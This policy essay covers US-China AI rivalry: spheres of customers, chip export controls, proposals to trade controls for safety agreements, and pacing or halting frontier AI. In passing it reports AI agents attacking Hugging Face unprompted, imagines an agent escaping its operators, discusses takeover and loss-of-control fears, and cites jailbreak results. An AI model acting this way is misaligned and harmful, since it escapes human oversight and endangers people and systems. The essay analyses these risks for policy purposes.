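The models row would probably cause the most trouble in Washington, where officials might ask why American chips should help a Chinese model win customers. They would break the understanding if they approved Nvidia shipments only on condition that Malaysian ministries dropped DeepSeek. Beijing would break it by holding up imports of Malaysian palm oil because inspectors in Johor had given Alibaba's records to American investigators. Both breaches are easy to imagine, and either government could describe its actions as ordinary trade policy.

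### Fewer confrontations and a division that lasts

The case for tolerance starts from the risk that the present contest will escalate. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls provoke Chinese escalation, until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. Officials who see every cloud contract in Jakarta or Nairobi as part of that struggle have a reason to retaliate each time they lose one, whereas under tolerance they could treat the loss as a lost sale. Tolerance would not remove China's largest grievance, however, which is the controls on chips for China itself.

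A division of customers might also last without much policing, because a government that has built its tax and health systems around one supplier needs years and a lot of money to replace it. Jamison similarly warns that foreign alternatives to American technology tend to last once they emerge. Washington would also give up no actual control over open models, since it cannot stop their spread anyway.

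Jamison, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, draws the opposite conclusion. He wants American AI to become "so ubiquitous and essential that the world cannot live without it". Tolerance would allow most of his programme, since he wants to win customers by selling to them. His reasoning is a bigger threat to tolerance than his methods, because he argues that each additional user gives developers data and feedback to improve their models. If he is right, the power with more customers will pull ahead, and the other will have a reason to take some of them away.

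That effect is probably modest for the most advanced models, which depend more on compute than on the number of users, though revenue from customers does help pay for compute. American tolerance of Chinese sales abroad therefore depends on rough parity, since an American government that thought those sales could give China a decisive lead would interfere with them.

### Countries that want both suppliers

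Third countries have not agreed to these spheres, and many are trying to avoid choosing between them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the country had been invited to join WAICO and was still considering it. The ministry also said that ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had no position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, an American-led AI coalition. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for AI to be a bridge for cooperation and for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke of moving beyond zero-sum competition and offered to host WAICO's regional office.

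A country like Cambodia might benefit from tolerance between the two powers if it could buy from both without punishment, but it would do badly if they came to treat its first large contract as permanent. Suppose Brazil buys a Chinese cloud system for its public hospitals, and four years later a new government asks American companies to replace it. Washington has done nothing wrong, but Beijing may suspect that American diplomats arranged the switch. If Washington discouraged its companies from bidding to keep the peace, Brazil would lose the option of an American replacement because of an understanding between the two powers that it had never seen.

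In some of the "countries that have chosen" a supplier, citizens also had little say in the choice. Myanmar, Belarus and Venezuela, for example, are founding members of WAICO. If one of these governments bought a Chinese system to watch its opponents, tolerance would require Washington not to force the system out, though Washington could still criticise the purchase and refuse to supply parts. This concern is a smaller version of Amodei's fear of autocratic blocs. A restrainer would give much the same reply, and would add that controlling which software a government buys is a poor way to free its citizens.

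### Safety standards across two systems

Separate systems could also make AI less safe. If each sphere had its own tests, a laboratory could pass the easier one and sell to countries that accept it, and neither power would have much incentive to raise its requirements if that meant losing customers. In Shanghai, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, but politics makes common tests harder to agree on. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, accuses Washington of using the AI talks to write global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

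Countries can use the same safety tests without buying from the same suppliers, though. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same airlines, and American and European regulators rely on much of each other's safety work. The United States and China could do the same for AI if both governments wanted to. The harm would come from treating a safety test as a sign of membership in one sphere or the other. Tolerating separate spheres does not require this, but it might encourage it.

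Accidents in third countries are a more immediate problem. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September connects only their two governments. If an AI agent running a Chinese model on American chips in Johor escaped its operators, Malaysian officials might be the first to find out. They would need to know whom to call, and each power would want to hear from them directly before the other gave its own version.

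## Loosening controls on AI chips

Even if Washington tolerated Chinese AI in third countries, Beijing would still object to the rules that keep advanced American chips out of China. Some Western critics also object, arguing variously that the controls fail and push China to make its own chips, that selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips, or that Washington could trade the controls for something it needs more.

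These arguments lead to different policies. If the controls do more harm than good, Washington should drop them whatever Beijing does. Keeping China dependent would require large and steady sales. An exchange would require Washington to keep the controls until Beijing offered something in return for lifting them. Only the exchange is clearly a form of accommodation. Nvidia and David Sacks have argued for sales as a way to preserve American primacy.

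### Self-reliance, dependence and exchange

A chip designer needs factories, but it also needs customers to pay for the next design, write software for the current one and report its faults. Before the controls, Chinese companies training large models had little reason to put up with Huawei's early faults when they could buy from Nvidia. Washington gave Huawei a protected home market by cutting off Nvidia's best chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats China's "whole-of-nation effort" to become independent of Western chip technology as more important than smuggling. Programmers adapted too, and Just Security cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as evidence that a shortage of hardware can lead to better software.

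This argument works if the controls bring forward the date when China can do without American chips, even if Huawei does not match Nvidia today. After that date, the United States would have lost both its Chinese customers and the ability to cut them off. Lost sales also leave American companies with less to spend on research. ITIF (2025), a think tank that studies technology policy, argued that American companies cannot dominate AI without access to global markets.

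Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022 and would have subsidised Huawei anyway. They also think enforcement could improve. One specialist told The Cipher Brief that technology for checking a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow smuggling and Huawei's progress, but that they are still worth having.

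One argument for loosening controls is that it would keep Chinese laboratories dependent on Nvidia's software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of their code. If Chinese laboratories could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, few would switch, and Huawei would lose the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Washington could still cut China off in a crisis. A Brookings commentary argues that loosening may be right if superintelligence is not imminent, because officials should weigh the advantage that controls preserve against the market position they give up. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research within two years would see little value in a market position whose benefits take ten years to arrive.

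A threat to stop selling chips is also weaker than it sounds, because chips that China has already bought keep working for years. Advocates of sales sometimes weaken their own case. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes Jensen Huang, who said while he ran Nvidia that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. If that were true, Chinese companies would hardly need Nvidia, and selling to them would create little dependence.

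Supporters of an exchange accept that the controls slow China down, but think a delay of some months is worth less to the United States than Chinese help in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Beijing has reason to offer that help only if the controls harm China, so the stronger the argument about self-reliance is, the less Washington can expect to get for lifting them.

### From the October 2022 rules to the H20

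The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The bureau also considers memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can fetch data, which is especially important for running a finished model.

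The first rules came out on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. They applied even to foreign manufacturers that used American technology, a legal device the first Trump administration had used against Huawei in 2020. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy in Biden's White House, says that officials expected AI to improve rapidly as developers used more compute. Not all of them were sure of this, but they thought the controls were worthwhile either way.

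Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that complied with the limits. A revised rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered those chips too, so Nvidia designed the H20, which was slow at calculation but had fast memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China, and Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July and later agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, as the Washington Examiner recounts. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

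| Chip or limit | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | Stopped in April 2025; allowed again from July |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 3,200 | None, since Huawei is Chinese |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
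| Ceiling for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 | Set in January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

By these figures, Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's processing performance. This comparison makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because it leaves out software, reliability and the number of chips each company can make. Nvidia also now has better chips than the H200. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and says they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

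### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025, weeks after meeting Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government rates the H200 as nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China.

On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directed officials to consider each export application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, Nvidia could send China and Macau at most half as many H200s as it shipped to customers in the United States. It had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used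 the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from the shipments.

The tests also gave Washington a way to collect money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States for testing before sending them to China. A White House proclamation that month put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips, and the tariff applied to the H200s when they arrived.

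Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200 chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at up to 100,000. China could therefore have received about 750,000 H200s under the lower limit, or a million under the higher one.

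Beijing then held up the H200s. According to Brookings, Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies by mid-May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run models on Chinese chips where possible.

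ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips were in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. On 19 September, Stan reported that Chinese customs officers were still blocking H200s. The August deliveries contradict that article's headline that no chips had shipped, but the trade was still very small compared with what Washington had approved.

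By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

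The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would work out to only $4,000 a chip. An eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about two million yuan in late 2025, or very roughly $35,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which fits much better with several companies receiving 10,000 each. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated it.

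### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire conceded to Mallaby that DeepSeek could legally have trained its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, along with some limits on remote access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but did not replace it for another eighteen months.

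The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), became public on 16 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Officials review these applications case by case. A data centre that starts selling such compute later must also get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where the US government sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company.

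The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies have a 90-day grace period. They must get a licence by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Press reports described the timing differently. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the rule took effect immediately, while Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

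Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A Chinese company that rents fifty chips to test medical software in Singapore falls far below it, while a laboratory training a leading model would far exceed it. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

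The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping and social media sites. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips in Johor to recommend videos to its users. An inspector would have to check that ByteDance was not also using the same chips to train a chatbot.

Since January, Washington has been more willing to let Chinese companies own H200s inside China than to let them use American chips abroad. The January policy allows officials to approve an H200 for Alibaba in Hangzhou but keeps a presumption of refusal for the same chip going to an Alibaba subsidiary in Johor. This makes some sense as a way to stop smuggling through third countries, but less as a way to keep control of the chips, because Washington can order a data centre in Johor to cut off a customer but cannot do the same in Hangzhou.

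### What the chip sales changed

Over the past year, Washington raised the performance of the chips it was willing to sell to China nearly sevenfold. What followed is weak evidence about the effects of loosening controls, because few of the chips reached China and much else changed at the same time.

An H200 performs about as many calculations as an H100 but has larger, faster memory. If Chinese companies received 70,000 H200s, they gained a little less compute than Cottier and Bye attribute to Huawei's whole Horinger data centre. That is useful to a few laboratories but small compared with what Washington licensed. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would equal more than seven Horingers, or about half of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Goujon and Reynolds project that looser controls would shrink America's advantage in compute, but that also depends on the chips arriving.

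Prices on the unofficial market are more informative than deliveries. By late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules forbid, cost more than 20 million. Chinese buyers would not pay so much if Huawei could supply an equally good machine. American and Chinese restrictions together cause a shortage, although part of the H200's price is due to Beijing's restrictions rather than Washington's.

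Chinese companies also found a substitute that complies with the export rules, Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers them all, they could matter far more to China than the few H200s it has received, especially for running models. Counting only licensed H200s could therefore miss much of the American hardware that Chinese companies use.

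**Chinese chipmaking.** If selling American chips to China slows Huawei down, Huawei should have lost customers once Washington permitted the sales. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a hostile account of the controls, says that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. This does not refute the argument for dependence, because Beijing restricted imports and Huawei hardly had to compete with the H200. But it does reveal a gap in the argument, since Beijing decides how dependent China becomes even when Washington permits sales.

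An advocate of sales could reply that the offer came too late, because the controls of 2022 and the H20 reversals of 2025 had already taught Beijing that American supplies were unreliable. On this view, uninterrupted sales would have left Huawei without a market. Nothing that happened in 2026 can rule this out. But if it is true, it is a reason not to loosen controls now, since a few more licences are unlikely to change Beijing's mind.

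Huawei's growth doesn't prove that the controls backfired either. A company can sell many more chips and still fall further behind the leader, as Feith's figures suggest Huawei is doing. Showing that the controls caused Huawei's growth would require estimating how much Beijing would have spent on chips without the controls.

Loosening chip controls had no clear effect on safety talks. Brookings reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May. They were not part of September's proposal for an incident channel either, and Xi still supported safety talks after the rules were tightened in November. Washington asked for a tariff payment in return for chips, not safety concessions, so none of this shows whether Beijing would have made such concessions.

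However, Washington has traded a different export control. On 30 September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended new restrictions on rare earths (Federal Register, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Beijing will evidently bargain over American export rules, at least when both sides offer to suspend similar measures. A promise to test AI models is less like an export rule, and its value is harder to judge.

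There is almost no evidence of how more American chips affect Chinese models. The few H200s arrived between August and November, so models trained on them may not be out yet. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad and distil American models throughout the period. The November rule may provide a better test. If the leading Chinese laboratories relied heavily on rented compute, and Washington refuses most licences, their progress should slow in the second half of 2027. If it does not, either they never needed the rented chips much or they have found a way round the rule.

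### Mallaby and McGuire

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in a January 2023 essay. He thought they could keep China from reaching the frontier and give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he had decided they had failed by that standard, because China had strong models about six months behind the American ones. McGuire, his colleague at the council, thinks Mallaby is judging the policy too soon.

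McGuire says DeepSeek's success in 2025 did not surprise him, because a laboratory could still build a good model with relatively few chips then. He expected the controls to hurt more as the best models required more compute, and he points out that Chinese companies themselves complain of a shortage. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time if the United States does not sell it many.

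That forecast depends on how quickly the computing needed to train a leading model grows. Suppose that training one takes 100,000 H100s for 100 days in 2026, and that the requirement triples each year. By 2028 it would be nine times as great, and a Chinese project with 200,000 H100s would need 450 days. Its model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. If the requirement grew by half each year instead, the same project would need about 113 days and could stay close behind. Better algorithms, distillation or a larger supply of Huawei chips would help it further.

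Mallaby also doubts that a lead of three to six months is worth much. A law firm that wants to use AI has to persuade its clients, protect their data and redesign its work, and a country whose firms do this quickly may gain more than one with a slightly better model. McGuire agrees that this could be true of a short lead, but says that no country could make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster. He adds that if China matched American models and was also faster at using them, the United States would be behind.

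So far the evidence slightly favours McGuire on the direction of change and Mallaby on its size. The Chinese lag may be growing, but even nine months is far less than 24. However, McGuire's forecast is for the next two years.

They disagree more deeply about what the United States should fear. Mallaby worries most about criminals and terrorists using open-weight models. A longer American lead postpones that danger without removing it. Even if Chinese laboratories were two years behind American companies, they could still publish a model that can help design a biological weapon. McGuire shares the concern, and admits that better algorithms may eventually let a dangerous model run on an ordinary computer. But since the best open models now come from China, he thinks limiting China's compute is the obvious first step. He calls joint management of AI with Beijing "profoundly more risky" than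 a large American advantage.

### What an exchange would involve

In May 2026, Mallaby told The Wire China, a business magazine, that he would keep the controls in place when opening talks with Beijing and offer to loosen or remove them in exchange for an agreement on safety. He called this "a trade worth considering". Under the agreement, each government would review powerful models before release, somewhat as regulators review new medicines, and both would stop their companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has a complete AI stack of its own. He compares this to the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He says he is not at all certain that Beijing would agree.

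His evidence that Beijing might be interested is thin. It comes mostly from about 30 conversations on an eight-day book tour, in which people kept raising AI safety unprompted. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Still, the conversations count against the common claim in Washington that nobody in China cares about AI safety.

McGuire argues that Washington need not make concessions to get cooperation that China wants anyway. He recalls that American officials quietly worked with the Soviet Union on devices that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because neither government wanted thieves or rogue officers to have one. The argument works well for guardrails that each side would keep out of self-interest, but less well for limits on open weights, where China would give up more. If chips have a place in a safety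 agreement, it is as compensation for such losses.

Offering concessions in exchange for cooperation on safety could make that cooperation harder to get. A column republished by the Jewish World Review in September argues that the two governments should keep talks on existential risks separate from their economic disputes. If Washington traded chips for an incident report, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next report until it received more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the value of the controls because they will not on their own prevent China from developing advanced AI.

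The agreement would also be hard to write. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who has debated Mallaby, points out that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, whereas the same AI model may be both useful and dangerous. The two governments could test models for specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would then have to agree on the tests and on what to do when a company's model failed one.

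Even a well-written agreement would favour Beijing, because Washington cannot take back a chip once Nvidia has delivered it, while Beijing could stop reviewing models at any time. Washington could instead release the chips in instalments, perhaps 50,000 after each six months in which Chinese laboratories complied, or offer rented compute. McGuire notes that the United States can cut off a Chinese laboratory's access to an American cloud, whereas a halt to chip exports takes years to have its full effect. Under the November rule, an official could license a data centre in Johor to rent 20,000 chips to Alibaba for as long as Beijing kept its side of the agreement. But Beijing might refuse an arrangement that let Washington cut off computing power to China's best laboratories during a crisis.

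When to make the offer depends partly on how soon Huawei could catch up with Nvidia. If it were about to, Washington would do well to trade the controls before they lost their value. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, which leaves time to negotiate, though the spread of dangerous open models may shorten that time. If McGuire is right that the controls will hurt China more each year, Washington will be able to ask for more later, but it will also be giving up a bigger advantage.

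Chips may also not be what the Chinese government wants most. Chinese companies are desperate for the H200, yet officials have left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. Beijing would probably value the machines that make advanced chips much more. McGuire describes the controls on those machines as the foundation of the whole policy, and a Chinese factory that obtained the machines could make chips for many years. Offering them might get Washington a better safety agreement, but Washington would then have much less to withhold if Beijing broke the agreement.

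## How AI risk advocates have responded

Many of those most worried about AI catastrophe would reject Mallaby's trade, although they want a safety agreement with Beijing as much as he does. They fear that a powerful AI system will escape human control or help someone kill millions of people, and they see chip controls as one of the few practical ways to prevent either. Others who share these fears think the controls intensify a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

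### Why chips matter for safety

A laboratory needs researchers, data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model. Researchers can change employers and a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick, but chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Few factories can make the best ones. Tens of thousands of chips in one place use as much electricity as a town and need cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. A government can therefore find large clusters of chips, count the chips and block further sales.

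Refusing to sell advanced chips to China seems to hurt Chinese laboratories. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

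The safety argument for denying China chips is that a lead gives developers time to test their models. A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend four months testing a model and still release it first, whereas one that is two weeks ahead may skip the tests. RAND's 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* describes even a lead of months as potentially important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

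This argument works best if the leader is also the more careful developer. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That is a large difference in protection against misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face, the incident that most alarmed Amodei, involved American models.

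### Location checks and data-centre audits

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these mechanisms could include periodic checks in which the chip contacts a server to confirm its location.

One way to check where a chip is relies on the speed of light. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys Nvidia chips, each with a secret key that nobody can copy. A server in nearby Singapore sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 200 kilometres. If a smuggler had taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away,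 the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem nearer.

A disconnected chip does not reply. The exporter could treat silence as a sign of smuggling, or design chips to stop working if they miss too many checks. The second option would be more effective, but foreign customers might not want to buy hardware that an American company could disable. CSIS asks whether such controls would preserve trust in American technology.

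A location check also can't show who is using a chip. The chips in Johor would pass every test while Alibaba trained a model on them from Hangzhou. Inspectors need records from inside the data centre to find out what chips are doing.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how AI companies could keep records of their compute use. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It would then sort the jobs by whether they helped to make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. A regulator, or the companies themselves, could then cap the share used for that research.

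Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They admit that safety research is difficult to separate from capabilities research, because much of it makes models more capable too.

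The scheme was designed for companies, but two governments could use the same kind of audit to check compliance with a treaty. Each government would also need other checks, because a company's logs cover only the chips it admits to having.

| Check | What inspectors learn | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records | How many chips exist | Make chips in a secret factory |
| Location checks | Where each chip is | Disconnect chips and report them as broken |
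| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | Spread chips over many small sites |
| Workload logs | What the declared chips are doing | Disguise training as work for customers |

A government that cheated on a large scale would probably have to defeat several of these checks at once, but no rival powers have tried them together. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verification "nascent", although nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American, European and Chinese authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the American and Chinese governments can cooperate.

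### Slowing down behind the controls

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to build powerful AI quickly, but in September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

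In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

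*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the last step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei needs the chip controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, losing a year of progress would put American companies behind them unless a chip shortage slowed China too. But keeping the controls makes his offer to Beijing unattractive, because China would have to accept a limit on its AI while the United States went on withholding chips. In return, China would get only protection from a danger that its leaders may not believe in.

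Companies that want to slow down together also need a way to measure how fast they are advancing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

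Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published its own loss figures. He agrees that companies need shared measures and must avoid self-improving AI without human oversight, but thinks a limit based on loss would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable. Under a limit between rival governments, a laboratory could also train a better model in secret and give inspectors the figures for an older one.

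### The race as the danger

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, attacked the entente strategy in 2024. He called the contest "not an arms race but a suicide race", in a passage quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, which studies AI risk. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either one finishes, because the winner loses control of its AI.

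If Tegmark is right, each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies whatever its rival does, just as each has a selfish reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but a government must believe him before it will act on that reason. Amodei thinks that developers can build powerful AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of their disagreement depends on how likely the leading country is to lose control of its AI. Finishing first is close to worthless if the chance is 90 per cent, but it matters a great deal which country finishes first if the chance is 1 per cent.

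Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubts that China is in a race towards a decisive strategic advantage. He calls the idea of such a race a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if governments act on it. Transformer, in an article based on research he took part in, notes that Beijing's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would require. If that remains true, the United States could slow down at less risk than Amodei fears, although the Chinese government could change its mind faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

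Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, combine this argument with older concerns from international relations. They argue that a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They want Washington to improve AI safety both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it doesn't yet seem determined to run.

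Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing usually treat as one. An AI that gives one country a decisive advantage might be possible in principle even if the United States can't build one soon. And even if it could, the attempt might not be worth the reaction it provoked. Mateusz observes that modern states have never imposed their will on the few people of North Sentinel Island, who use Stone Age tools. The comparison is weak because nobody has much to gain from doing so. The more useful point is that an AI could be capable of taking over or wrecking civilisation without being a reliable weapon for any government, so someone can doubt that either country will win and still expect a disaster.

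In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make factories, alliances and supply lines irrelevant. Bauschard nevertheless agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues.

### A halt that inspectors could check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, wants to halt frontier AI development. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a small fraction of what frontier models use. Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty needs China's consent because Chinese laboratories could otherwise continue after American ones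 stopped. It also needs controls on chips because neither government would trust the other's promise to comply.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a long delay rather than a ban. The world postpones superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and lets dozens of companies in different countries catch up with the leaders. It also adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down. In announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The plan would produce something close to parity, with limits on how fast anyone could advance.

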